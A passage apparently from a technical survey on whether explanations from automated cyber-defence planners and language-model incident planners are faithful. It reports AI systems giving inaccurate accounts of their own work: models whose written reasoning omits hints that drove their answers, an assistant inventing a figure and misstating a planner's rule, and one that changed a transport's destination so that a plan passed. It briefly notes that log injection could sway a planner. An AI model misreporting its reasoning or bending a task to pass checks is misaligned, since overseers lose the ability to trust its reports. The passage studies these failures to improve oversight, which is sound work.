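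One of the 24 is Znn, the news site from the Rainbow experiment. The review groups Znn with other web services and lists attributes for the group, such as response time and cost. The review doesn't mention malicious clients or the annoyance caused by countermeasures, which were half of what Rainbow tracked during the attack. It lists security only as an attribute of some connected devices.

In the November 2021 talk, Garlan and his colleagues left cybersecurity to future work. Garlan reported in April 2022 that work was continuing on explanations for "self-adaptive/self-protecting systems", but his January 2023 report announces the published papers without describing a security application. *Focusing on What Matters*, a further article by Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues, covers software architecture, smart manufacturing and service robots. None of these publications applies the method to a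 planner that chooses mitigation plans, although groups outside the project may have tried it.

### ExTrA and the spread of a virus

The team's work that comes closest to security is about software design. *ExTrA* (Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues, 2023) uses principal component analysis and decision trees to show software architects which design choices affect a system's qualities. The rows of the table are alternative designs instead of plans under different weights, and a program calculates the qualities of each design.

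In one case, a virus starts at a corner machine in a network and must break through a neighbour's firewall before it can try to infect that neighbour. "Barrier" machines between the low and high parts of the network are better at detecting the virus. The designer wants to keep it out of the high part, or at least make it need as many attempts as possible to get there. The researchers compared three rules about which traffic must pass through a barrier, using 60,000 samples for each.

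Under all three rules, the most influential factor was the chance that an attack on a machine succeeds. The second most influential factor depended on the rule. When only traffic between the low and high parts had to pass a barrier, more connections among the high machines helped the virus spread. When all traffic had to pass a barrier, more connections among the barriers were associated with fewer infections. When no traffic had to pass a barrier, the layout hardly mattered. A defender could learn from these results where rewiring the network would help, but not how to respond to a virus that is already spreading.

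In the other case, a medical service that monitors patients remotely, the researchers checked the explanations by making one alarm service much less reliable and repeating the analysis. The plot and the tree then both linked that service to lower reliability instead of higher. A security team could test its own summary in the same way, by altering one countermeasure in the model and checking that the explanation changes to match.

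On average, ExTrA cut the number of variables by 72 per cent, and its two axes captured 88 per cent of the variation. These figures are better than those for plans, but they come from different systems and data, so they don't show that designs are inherently easier to summarise. Clustering added little in these cases because it mostly separated cheap, slow, unreliable designs from expensive, fast, reliable ones, which the plot had already shown.

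The medical case also shows that an operator who looks only at the plot can miss an important variable. The number of times the system retries a service that doesn't respond was the strongest predictor of reliability in the decision tree, but Cámara and colleagues found that it wasn't among the relevant variables in the plot. A variable can determine one quality while contributing little to the overall variation.

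SoS-VO says this design work also applies to explaining decisions at run time when there are many possible actions. This is plausible because the later method for plans uses the same techniques, but neither the virus case nor the medical case tests it.

### When the summary is wrong about the plan

Suppose a planner protects fifty machines and its plans fall into two families, "cut off early" and "keep services running". The current plan belongs to the second family but also isolates the payroll server, which other plans in that family almost never do. An operator who approves the plan based on the family's description will be surprised when payroll stops, because the description is accurate for the family as a whole but wrong about this plan.

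Statistical techniques make this kind of mistake easy because they measure variation rather than harm. An action that appears in two plans out of two hundred contributes almost nothing to the variation, even if it shuts down a hospital ward. The method of Wohlrab and colleagues drops any action that appears in every plan, because it removes columns with only one value before the analysis. If every plan locked all administrators out, the summary would leave this out. The omission is reasonable when the reader is comparing weights, but someone approving a plan needs to know about the lockout.

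Varying the weights also never leads the system to choose plan D, which it can select only when a limit is set, so the operator might conclude that there is no plan between isolating the server and blocking the traffic.

A summary can also go out of date during an attack. If new evidence raised plan B's expected exposure from 10 to 14 thousand records, B would still be preferred, but the weight on downtime at which plan A becomes preferable would rise from 0.68 to 0.92. The current weight is 1, so a decision that had looked fairly secure would now be close. Both demonstrations used a fixed model, but an intruder's progress changes the model's starting state and often its probabilities.

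The safest use of a family is therefore to introduce the current plan. A system could give the family's description and then list every important action where the current plan differs from it, starting with the payroll server. The expected totals should also come from the current plan, not the family's average.

### Calculating conflicts exactly

A different approach avoids samples and families. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, let the user name properties that a policy should have, such as a maximum expected cost or a minimum probability of some outcome. Their program calculates which combinations no policy can achieve. (SSP stands for stochastic shortest path, a planning problem in which a policy must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.)

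The paper's example is an aircraft that may drift off course. One policy has a probability of about 0.78 of avoiding thunderstorms but only 0.17 of avoiding heavy traffic. Another lowers the storm figure slightly, to 0.75, and raises the traffic figure to 0.36. The program can show the user that no policy with any chance of avoiding the storms does better than 0.36 for traffic. In the invented security case, it would find that limits of 9,000 records and 50 minutes' downtime are compatible, because plan D meets both.

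The user has to know which properties to ask about, whereas clustering may reveal a kind of plan that nobody had considered. Finding the exact answer also takes a lot of computation. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of properties is achievable is harder in the worst case than finding a plan. Their proof covers the compact models planners normally use and policies that don't choose at random, and it assumes that two classes of problems are different, as most theorists believe. Their program can report conflicts as it finds them, so a user who stops it early still has correct answers, but not necessarily all of them.

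## What makes an explanation faithful to the decision

A faithful explanation reports what determined the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An operator who reads that isolating the server was "not worth the extra downtime" will probably take this as the reason the planner chose plan B, but the sentence could be true and convincing without being the reason. Suppose the system said it had blocked the intruder's traffic to preserve evidence. An experienced operator might accept this, but the planner doesn't take evidence into account, so evidence can't have affected its choice.

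Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a software prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge believes it shows how the software reached its prediction. An operator who must approve a mitigation plan runs the same risk.

A correct argument for a decision isn't necessarily a faithful explanation of it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers systems that combine images and text, uses a definition by Camburu that distinguishes how a model decided from what would justify its answer. For example, a security expert could give excellent reasons for plan B that have nothing to do with the planner's weights.

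An explanation can be faithful without being complete. The comparison of B with A leaves out plans C and D but is still faithful. An omission makes an explanation unfaithful when the missing part decided the choice. In the earlier case of the secret investigation, for example, an explanation that cited only downtime would be unfaithful. A very complete record can also explain little. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI based on rules and logic, describes early expert systems that listed the rules behind a decision but gave no information about the system's goals or strategy. A log of every step in a planner's calculation would have the same fault.

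### The argument that these explanations are faithful by construction

Explanations of the Carnegie Mellon kind seem to have an advantage over explanations that engineers attach to a neural network afterwards. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The system computes the explanation from the model that produced the plan.
2. The sentences report quantities from that model.
3. The reason they give is what decided the choice.

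If all three are true, the explanation is faithful because of how the system builds it. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in neural networks that gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Čyras and colleagues argue that a modern reasoning system isn't explainable merely because it works with meaningful symbols.

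### Whether the explanation comes from the same model

Sukkerd and colleagues use one model for both planning and explaining, while other designs use two. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding a separate "explanation model" to a system, which engineers can write by hand or the system can learn from observations. In the paper's example, a driver-assistance system tells a car to stop before roadworks. A tree lists possible causes of stopping, each with a condition to check and a sentence to display.

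Blumreiter and colleagues point out that engineers can build such a tree at any time, because it does not depend on how the system works inside. This is convenient, but it means the tree can include a condition that was true but did not influence the decision. For example, a security system whose tree contained the sentence "I isolated the server because it was sending data abroad" would display it whenever the server was sending data abroad, even if the planner had isolated the server for another reason.

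The other proposal comes closer to using a single model. Engineers write rules that can run the system directly, and add a reason to each rule as a comment. The rule itself produces the behaviour, but if somebody changes it without updating the comment, the car will follow the new rule and display the old reason.

A planner's own model can also change between planning and explaining. Suppose the system chose plan B when it expected 10 thousand exposed records, and new evidence then raised the estimate to 16 thousand. B now scores 73 points, which is worse than A's 71, so an explanation computed from the current model can't justify B. The system should store the model and weights with each plan and use that copy to explain the plan. It should separately warn the operator that B is no longer the best plan.

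Some changes to the model are deliberate. To answer a question such as "Why not use a different action?", Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, builds a hypothetical model from the question and plans again. Comparing the two plans is fair as long as nothing else changes. Sarwar's tool works with two planners, and if one had produced the original plan and the other the alternative, part of the difference might come from the planners. Simplifying a model can also be harmless. In AWARE-RG, an attack that fails in a simplified model also fails in the full one.

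### What a count of events hides

An explanation may come from the right model and still leave out numbers the planner used. This happens when the planner scores harms on an invented severity scale but the system reports them as event counts.

On the earlier scale, a network scan counts as 1 point and a stolen password as 3. The chosen plan leads to two scans and one stolen password, or 5 points. An alternative leads to six scans and no stolen password, or 6 points, so the planner treats it as worse on severity. An operator who sees that the alternative has four more scans and one fewer stolen password would probably call it an improvement. Both counts are correct, but they don't show that the planner counted this difference against the alternative.

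The system could report the points along with the counts, for example "two scans at 1 point each and one stolen password at 3 points". The operator could then object that a stolen password should count for more than three scans.

### Whether the stated reason decided the choice

The planner usually hasn't considered plan A and rejected it, so the ending of the Carnegie Mellon template, "I decided not to do that because", is usually false if taken literally. A planner may work backwards through the states, or solve one set of equations for the whole problem, without comparing A and B as complete plans. The system finds A later, in a separate search with a limit on exposure.

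The reason can still be a good one. Because plan B has the lowest total cost, every other plan $\pi$ satisfies

$$\sum_i k_i \left( J_i^{\pi} - J_i^{B} \right) \ge 0,$$

where $k_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $J_i$ is a plan's expected total for it. In other words, whatever the other plan improves never outweighs what it makes worse. If this had been false for even one plan, the planner would have chosen something other than B. The choice therefore depended on the comparison with A coming out as it did, although the planner never made that comparison directly.

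This defence assumes that the planner finds the best plan. A planner that returns a plan that is only good enough may have missed one with a lower total, and "not worth it" would describe that plan falsely. The system can guard against this by checking the total before printing the sentence.

#### Plan D as the hard case

If the explanation uses plan A as the alternative, the operator can also correctly infer how other priorities would change the plan. If an operator thinks exposed records matter more and raises the weight on a thousand records from 3 to 6, the planner will choose A.

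Now suppose the system offers plan D, the partial shutdown. The operator reads that D would expose 2,000 fewer records but add 35 minutes of downtime, and that the lower exposure was not worth the downtime. The arithmetic is right, since D saves 6 points on records and adds 35 on downtime. The operator will naturally conclude that a higher weight on records would lead to D. It leads to A instead:

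| Weight on a thousand records | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of D | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 | 55 | 84 | B |
| 6 | 77 | 85 | 108 | A |
| 17.5 | 100 | 200 | 200 | A |
| 20 | 105 | 225 | 220 | A |

D becomes better than B only when the weight exceeds 17.5, and by then A costs less than half as much as either. Lowering the weight on downtime also makes A the best option.

No positive weights select D because, as the section on values showed, a mixture of A and B is better. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studies an agent that serves two people with different goals. It proves that if the agent may pick one of several plans at random and then follow it, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when some set of weights selects it. D isn't Pareto-optimal by that standard, and it qualifies here only because Sukkerd and colleagues exclude random mixtures.

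*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the shape of the Pareto front, the boundary formed by the Pareto-optimal results, when mixtures are allowed. For any set of weights, a corner of the front always gives a best plan, and every other point on the front is a mixture of corners. On a graph of the invented plans, A and B are corners, while D lies on the worse side of the line between them.

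Other ways of scoring plans can select D. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), a paper on fair decision rules, gives an example with three Pareto-optimal rules. Weighted sums can find only two of them, but weighted Tchebycheff scoring finds all three. It scores a plan by its largest weighted shortfall from the best available value on any one harm. If the shortfall counts 1 point for every thousand records and 0.15 for every minute of downtime, leaving analyst hours aside, D wins with the lowest score, 6.75, against 8 for B and 9 for A. The effect of giving records more weight therefore depends on how the planner combines the harms, and the operator can't learn that from "not worth it".

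Taken literally, the template's sentence only compares totals, so it is faithful for both A and D. But operators will also use the reason to work out what to change, and the same wording leads them to a conclusion that is correct for only one of the two plans. The system could run the planner again with a higher weight on records and add the result: "Giving exposed records more weight would lead me to isolate the server now. Only limits on both exposure and downtime would lead to a partial shutdown."

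### Testing faithfulness by changing the weights

That extra run is a simple test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test for software that highlights the words behind its decision. Researchers erase the highlighted words and see whether the decision changes. For a planner, the tester changes the weight cited in the explanation, plans again and checks whether the new plan is the one the explanation implied. The comparison of B with D fails this test, but the comparison of B with A passes. It gives downtime as the reason against A, so A should win if downtime matters much less, and A does win once the weight on downtime falls below 0.68.

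The tester should change the weight in the planner that runs the defence, because testing an outdated copy would only show whether the explanation matches that copy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It also mentions a finding that some methods for explaining neural networks give the same output even after researchers replace the network's internal numbers with random ones, which means those methods explain nothing about the network.

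Scrambling a planner's weights would be a comparable test, but one case may reveal very little. In the invented case, the three attributes have weights of 3, 1 and 5. Plan B is still the best in four of the five other ways to assign those weights, and an explanation that listed only B's expected harms would rightly stay the same in those four. The tester needs changes large enough to switch the plan, and the switching points in the previous section can help find them.

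Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful explanations of complex models will ever exist, and propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. A security team could do the same. In an invented example, it might find that the implied switch occurs in 95 of 100 test cases with one compromised server but in only 70 of 100 once the intruder has spread. Operators would then know when to treat the stated reasons with more caution.

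Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful doesn't establish that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation, so the judgement of those who do need it measures plausibility. An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights meaningful words at random when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, although the highlighted words had no influence on the answer. Sukkerd and colleagues evaluated their explanations with people, so their experiment measures usefulness. The case for faithfulness still depends on how the system builds the explanation.

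Planners are at least easier to test than language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe a language model's decision process directly. They rely on indirect measures that make different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. A planner's weights are written down, and anyone with access can change one and run the planner again. (A defender trained by trial and error may have no such list.)

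### When a language model rewords the output

The Carnegie Mellon template is reliable but stiff, and several newer systems use a language model to turn a planner's output into ordinary prose. This adds a step that the argument from construction doesn't cover. In i-EXAM, the network-hardening tool by Podder and colleagues, the formal guarantees apply to the attack plans. A language model then describes why those plans fail, and the paper reports no test of these descriptions.

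The most detailed measurements come from space exploration. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for a simulated moon rover that has to drill at three sites and reach its goal within 24 hours. The rover's planner estimates the value of different routes by simulating many journeys. The assistant's language model can run the planner under new conditions and look up documents, source code and results. Ho and colleagues asked the assistant 115 questions and measured the share of factual claims in its answers that the data supported.

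With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the share was 26.7 per cent when the model was given only the question. It rose to 56.1 per cent with instructions to avoid unsupported claims, 72.6 per cent with access to the planner as well, and 90.9 per cent with the documents and results added. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the scoring, and its scores matched human labels in 87.8 per cent of a hand-checked sample.

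Even 90.9 per cent is low for an explanation that contains many figures. If errors were independent, a text with eight claims would be entirely correct less than half the time. In practice errors probably cluster, so more texts would be entirely correct, but the operator still wouldn't know which ones.

When Ho and colleagues swapped the two models, Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 65.3 per cent as the assistant. But GPT-5.4 was then the scorer, and it matched the human labels in only half of the sample, so this figure is weak evidence of which model is more faithful.

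When asked how much of the 24 hours remained, Claude Opus 4.8 broke the margin down by segment and claimed that one segment contributed 1.4 hours, a figure that none of the tools had supplied. A program could catch this error by comparing every number in the text with the planner's output. Some other answers misstated how the planner ranks possible drill sites. It uses a weighted sum of scientific value and uncertainty, but these answers claimed that it put value first and used uncertainty only to break ties. Comparing numbers could miss this error, because every number in such an answer may be correct.

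A security operator given that kind of answer about analysts' time would expect the weight on that time to matter only if two plans were otherwise equal. But in the invented case, raising the weight on an analyst hour above 13 switches the plan from B to A.

Ho and colleagues also instructed the assistant to use the scientists' vocabulary and avoid terms such as "reward function". This makes the answers easier to read, but the reward function defines the planner's priorities. Their measure of faithfulness checks whether the data support each claim, so an answer could receive a perfect score by listing correct facts about a route without explaining why the planner chose it.

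Measures of text similarity are weaker still. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, had a language model shorten 153 comparisons of a robot's plans. The most detailed comparisons shrank from about 1,789 words to 132 on average. To check that the meaning had survived, they compared how often each word occurred before and after, and the similarity averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the level of detail. But this measure ignores word order, so "Isolating exposes fewer records than blocking" and "Blocking exposes fewer records than isolating" would score a perfect 1. The paper's shortened example is accurate, so the method may work well, but these scores can't show that it does.

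*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models both to interpret questions and to word the answers. In a check of 100 questions, the system interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the failures, it sent a question that needed a new calculation straight to the model that words the answers. The paper leaves the correctness of the summarised answers out of scope, but it matters in this system because the main task in the study had 224 conflicts between goals and the language model had to select which to mention.

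*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) tested an assistant that plans production steps. The assistant described the planner's output correctly for all four solvable tasks in each of five repetitions, which is encouraging, but four tasks are very few. For one unsolvable task, in two of five repetitions, the assistant suggested changing the destination of a transport to its starting point. The planner then found a valid plan, but it left out the transport that the user wanted.

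Giving a language model the right information seems to help more than giving it just any information. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found far fewer invented statements when the model received the path of decisions that led to an action. When it received only the state, it sometimes invented more than when it received no record of behaviour at all, apparently because it made fewer assumptions when it had no information. Invented statements also had no significant correlation with how well the model predicted the agent's actions, so a model that predicts correctly may still give an unsound explanation.

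It is probably safest to have the planner fill in the figures and the direction of each comparison, and the language model write only the words around them. The reason given for the choice still has to be checked with the weight-changing test. Almost all these measurements come from robots, manufacturing and everyday planning tasks. The closest figures from security are AWARE-RG's rates of unsupported claims.

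### A faithful explanation of a wrong model

A faithful explanation repeats any mistakes in the planner's model. Suppose the organisation installed a standby server last month that takes over within five minutes, but nobody updated the planner. The planner still uses an estimate of 60 minutes of downtime for isolation, so it chooses plan B and explains that plan A isn't worth the extra downtime. This explanation is faithful because it gives the reason the planner chose B, even though B is the worse plan. With five minutes of downtime, A would score 16 points, while B would score at least 45 even if the standby removed all of B's downtime.

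But the explanation includes the figure of 60 minutes, so an operator who remembers the new server can challenge it. An explanation such as "Blocking the traffic is a proportionate response that keeps services running" is plausible but gives the operator nothing to check. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should explain a model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones, and explanations are most valuable to an operator when the decision is wrong.

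The system must also be able to accept the correction. Sarwar describes model reconciliation, in which the system and a person have different models of a problem and the system explains itself by updating the person's model. This works when the system's model is more accurate, but the operator knows more about the standby server, so the operator has to update the system's model instead. The operator should be able to enter the correct value, five minutes, and have the planner run again.

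An operator can only challenge errors that appear in the explanation. Plan B's 10 thousand exposed records are an average that includes the chance of the patch failing, but the template leaves out that chance. If the planner assumed the patch works nine times in ten, an operator who has seen it fail twice this week wouldn't know to object.

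## Defenders whose values are learned rather than written down

A planner uses its weights every time it plans, so an explanation can cite them. A defender trained by reinforcement learning does not need its reward after training. It uses a neural network to turn a description of the current situation into a choice of action. The designers know what they rewarded, but they have to infer from the defender's behaviour what it learned to pursue.

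Under the rewards in NetForge RL, a defender should isolate a machine once the chance that it is compromised passes 29 per cent. A defender trained on those rewards might wait until the chance reaches 50 per cent, perhaps because its training stopped too early. An explanation based on the rewards would then give the operator the wrong threshold.

Such an explanation is also harder to test than a planner's, because changing the reward means training a new network, and the new network's behaviour may not show why the old one acted as it did. A better test is to give the same network situations that differ only in the probability of compromise and note where its choice changes. This measures the network's actual threshold, but only for the situations tested.

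### C-MADF's restricted actions

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) try to make a trained defender easier to supervise by limiting its actions and having a second policy challenge the first. They call the system the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF).

C-MADF first searches old logs for causes and effects among variables such as running processes, logins and network traffic. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent after accounting for others. For instance, failed logins and outgoing traffic might rise together only because both rise during office hours.

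The system then combines this causal graph with a list of investigation stages that people have defined, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution, to produce a roadmap of permitted moves. The defender has 18 high-level actions, and at each stage the software sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero, so the defender can't jump from an initial alert to "threat mitigated" without collecting evidence. If the causal evidence for a move is weak, the software allows the move but monitors it more closely and may call the operator.

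The roadmap lets the system reliably explain why an action wasn't allowed. For example, if an operator asks why the defender didn't isolate a server at once, the system can answer that the roadmap required more evidence first, and anyone can check the roadmap. But when the roadmap permits several actions, it doesn't explain why the defender chose one of them.

The roadmap may also be wrong, because the software learned part of it from data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each step has at most a probability $\rho$ of following a false causal link, an investigation of $T$ steps will contain at most $\rho T$ such steps on average. If $\rho$ is 5 per cent and the investigation has 20 steps, the average is at most one. The theorem doesn't give the value of $\rho$ for an organisation's own network.

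### Two policies with different priorities

Two trained policies choose among the permitted actions. The "Blue Team" policy earns most of its reward by stopping threats, and the "Red Team" policy by opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. This Red Team never attacks, although a red team in security normally plays the attacker. Both policies use the same network design, so any difference in their behaviour should come from their rewards.

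The software measures how far the policies disagree and hands the case to the operator when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. One of the measures Zhang and colleagues propose is the distance between the values that the two policies assign to the actions:

$$D(s) = \lVert Q_B(s,\cdot) - Q_R(s,\cdot) \rVert_2.$$

This distance can be misleading when the rewards have different sizes. Suppose the Blue Team values isolating a server at 10 and waiting at 4, while the Red Team values them at 3 and 1. Both prefer isolation, yet the distance is 7.6. If the Red Team instead valued isolation at 6 and waiting at 7, it would prefer to wait, but the distance would fall to 5. With a threshold of 6, the system would call the operator in the first case, where the policies agree, but not in the second, where they disagree. Comparing the probabilities of the actions, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest,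 is less prone to this problem.

The interface shows the operator which action each policy recommends, the evidence for and against that action, how much the policies disagree, and the projected cost and benefit of each candidate action. This is useful because the operator sees a real alternative and a reason to doubt the recommendation.

The interface is less useful for explaining why the defender rejected the alternative. Each network combines every part of its reward into a single value per action, so the interface can't show how much downtime counted against isolation. Reward decomposition would require networks that learn a separate value for each part. The final action also depends on an arbitration step. The paper lists its inputs (the two proposals, the disagreement and some safety rules) but doesn't explain how they determine the result, so even a perfect account of the Blue Team's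 preference could leave out the reason for the final action.

### What the transparency score measures

C-MADF also gives each decision an "Explainability-Transparency Score" between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ETS} = w_1\,\text{Clarity} + w_2\,\text{Completeness} + w_3\,\text{Confidence}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and each component is itself a weighted sum of three measurements:

| Component | What raises it |
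|---|---|
| Clarity | A few input features account for most of the decision; a simple linear formula approximates the network nearby; small changes to the input don't reorder the actions |
| Completeness | The training memory contains many similar situations; the policy takes varied actions in similar situations; many different features contribute |
| Confidence | The policy strongly prefers one action; repeated estimates of that action's value agree; the two policies agree |

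Some of these measurements conflict, because clarity rises when a few features dominate and completeness rises when many contribute. A policy that acts differently in nearly identical situations scores higher on completeness and lower on clarity and confidence. With equal weights, a decision that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 on the three components gets the same total, 0.8, as one that scores 0.7, 0.7 and 1. An operator would want to know which one it was, since in one case the network has low confidence in its choice.

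The system hands over the decision if the score is too low, or if the policies disagree too much despite a good score. But the paper gives two versions of the confidence formula, which treat disagreement differently. At a disagreement of 3, the relevant term is 0.05 in one and 0.25 in the other. An organisation would have to find out which version its software uses before setting a threshold.

The formula uses no information about the operator or the words and pictures the operator sees. A screen that explains a decision in plain English, with expected downtime and records exposed, would get the same score as one that lists the raw names of forty network features, regardless of how much the operator understood.

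Zhang and colleagues fit the weights so that the score predicts whether a recommendation is correct, consistent with the causal model and stable under small changes. They describe the score as a proxy for the system's reliability, and suggest that future tests measure how quickly operators decide, how often they override the system and how much mental effort they report. "Reliability score" would have been a more accurate name. It could still help decide when to call a person, as long as the operator doesn't read 0.9 as "90 per cent explained".

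### What the C-MADF experiments tested

The experiments used CICIoT2023, a public collection of ordinary and malicious traffic from connected devices, recorded in a laboratory. Each system labelled cases as attacks or harmless. Precision is the share of alarms that were real attacks, recall is the share of attacks detected, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases labelled as attacks.

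| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost, the best of three published detectors | 0.985 | 0.941 | 8.4% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.903 | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| Blue Team alone | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| Red Team alone | 0.957 | 0.972 | 25.1% |

The full system did clearly better than the published detectors, whose false-positive rates ranged from 8.4 to 11.2 per cent. But these figures imply roughly six attacks for every harmless case in the test data, whereas attacks on a real network are usually rare. If one case in a thousand were an attack, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false at the same recall and false-positive rate. The test also measured only detection, so it counted wrong labels as false positives but did not count servers isolated unnecessarily.

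Zhang and colleagues rewarded the Red Team for preventing false alarms and the Blue Team mainly for stopping threats. Yet the last two rows of the table show that the Red Team on its own raised more false alarms than the Blue Team. They say that removing the Blue Team shows its role in keeping detection sensitive, but recall rose when they removed it. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were only three training runs. Even so, an interface that told operators that the Red Team is "the cautious policy" would be describing its reward, and these results don't show that it behaves cautiously.

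The paper reports that high transparency scores go with strong causal support and close agreement between the policies, but it gives no figures. Agreement is part of the score, so some of that relationship would appear however good or bad the explanations were. The experiments didn't include any operators.

### Language models that plan a response

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes further training a small version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to plan the recovery from an attack. The researchers used 68,000 examples, each with an instruction, a correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it. Only 500 examples came from attacks on their own test network. Two larger language models generated the rest, so the planner learned what a good reason looks like mostly from text written by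 those models.

The planner describes progress with six yes-or-no facts: whether the defenders have contained the attack, worked out its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. At each step, the language model generates three possible actions. The program runs three simulations of each action, in which the model repeatedly predicts the new facts and the next action until all six facts are true. The program then picks the action with the shortest expected recovery.

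In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) prompt the model to explain, along with each action it suggests, why it selected the action and why the action is needed. The model writes these explanations before the program compares the three suggestions, so every suggestion comes with a reason for its selection, including any that the program later discards. An explanation may correctly describe what an action is good for, but it can't include the program's reason for choosing that action over the others, because the program hadn't yet chosen.

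The 2026 planner also has a rule for holding back. If the predicted recovery times $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ differ too much, it takes this as a sign of hallucination, meaning that the model may have suggested an action that sounds sensible but brings recovery no closer. It acts only if

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{0.9}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big(T_i-\bar T\big)^2\Big) > 0.9,$$

where $\bar T$ is the average of the three. Otherwise it asks for feedback, from an expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the network, and tries again.

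This condition is stricter than it looks, since predictions of 5, 5 and 6 remaining steps give 0.82 and the planner does not proceed. To pass, all three predictions must lie within about 0.84 of a step of each other. If they are whole numbers, they must be equal, and the program then breaks the tie at random. The random choice is harmless when the three suggestions are the same action in different words. But "isolate the server" and "block the intruder's traffic" could also have equal predictions, and the operator would then read a confident reason for an action chosen by chance.

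The written reason may also cite a value that isn't part of the comparison. The prompt tells the model to minimise unnecessary disruption, but the program compares only the number of steps to recovery. In the invented case, isolating the server causes 60 minutes of downtime and blocking the traffic causes 10, but each could count as one step. Hammar and colleagues note that an organisation could add constraints, such as keeping a service available to clients.

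On 25 recorded incidents from four datasets, the 2026 planner needed 12.02 steps on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for the best of three much larger language models. Removing the rule for holding back raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2 to 6 per cent. Both papers measure only the actions: how many steps recovery took, how many actions were ineffective and how often recovery failed. Neither reports checking whether the stated reasons matched what drove the suggestions.

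That gap matters because Hammar and colleagues recommend in the 2025 paper that a person validate the planner's actions before execution in most cases. An operator with little time will probably judge an action partly by the reason given for it.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Experiments on general-purpose language models give some idea of how far to trust such reasons. Many current models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A common test is to put a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning acknowledges using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a sentence before a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, always one the model did not choose without the hint. The researchers then examine only the cases where the model switches to the professor's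 answer. The hint almost certainly influenced those switches, so reasoning that doesn't mention the professor seems to leave out a cause.

Models often do leave it out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a rate below 20 per cent for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Both papers may well be citing the same study, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

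It also matters which text the operator reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The explanations from Hammar and colleagues' planner are part of the final answer, which the model writes after its chain of thought. If the same gap exists there, an operator could learn more from the chain of thought, though few people would want to read such a long text during an attack.

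*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to equating faithfulness with mentioning the hint. A model can mention the hint without being influenced by it, and a word search can't detect this. A model can also omit the hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning honestly. For example, the hint might lead the model to reconsider an option and find a sound argument for it, in which case the argument would be part of the cause of its answer.

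Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a chain of thought short, reword it or add mistakes, and check whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise inserts errors to test whether the written steps constrain what the model writes next. To test a security planner this way, a researcher might change "the malware is on server 12" to "server 14" in its reasoning. If the planner still isolated server 12, the sentence probably didn't determine the action, although the planner might have noticed the error and corrected it.

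*Lie to Me* concludes from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An organisation therefore can't use rates measured on exam-style questions to determine how often its incident planner omits a cause from its explanations. It could measure this by adding a line such as "the night shift suspects ransomware" to incident reports and counting how often the action changes and how often the explanation mentions the night shift. An attacker who can write to the logs could also add such a line.

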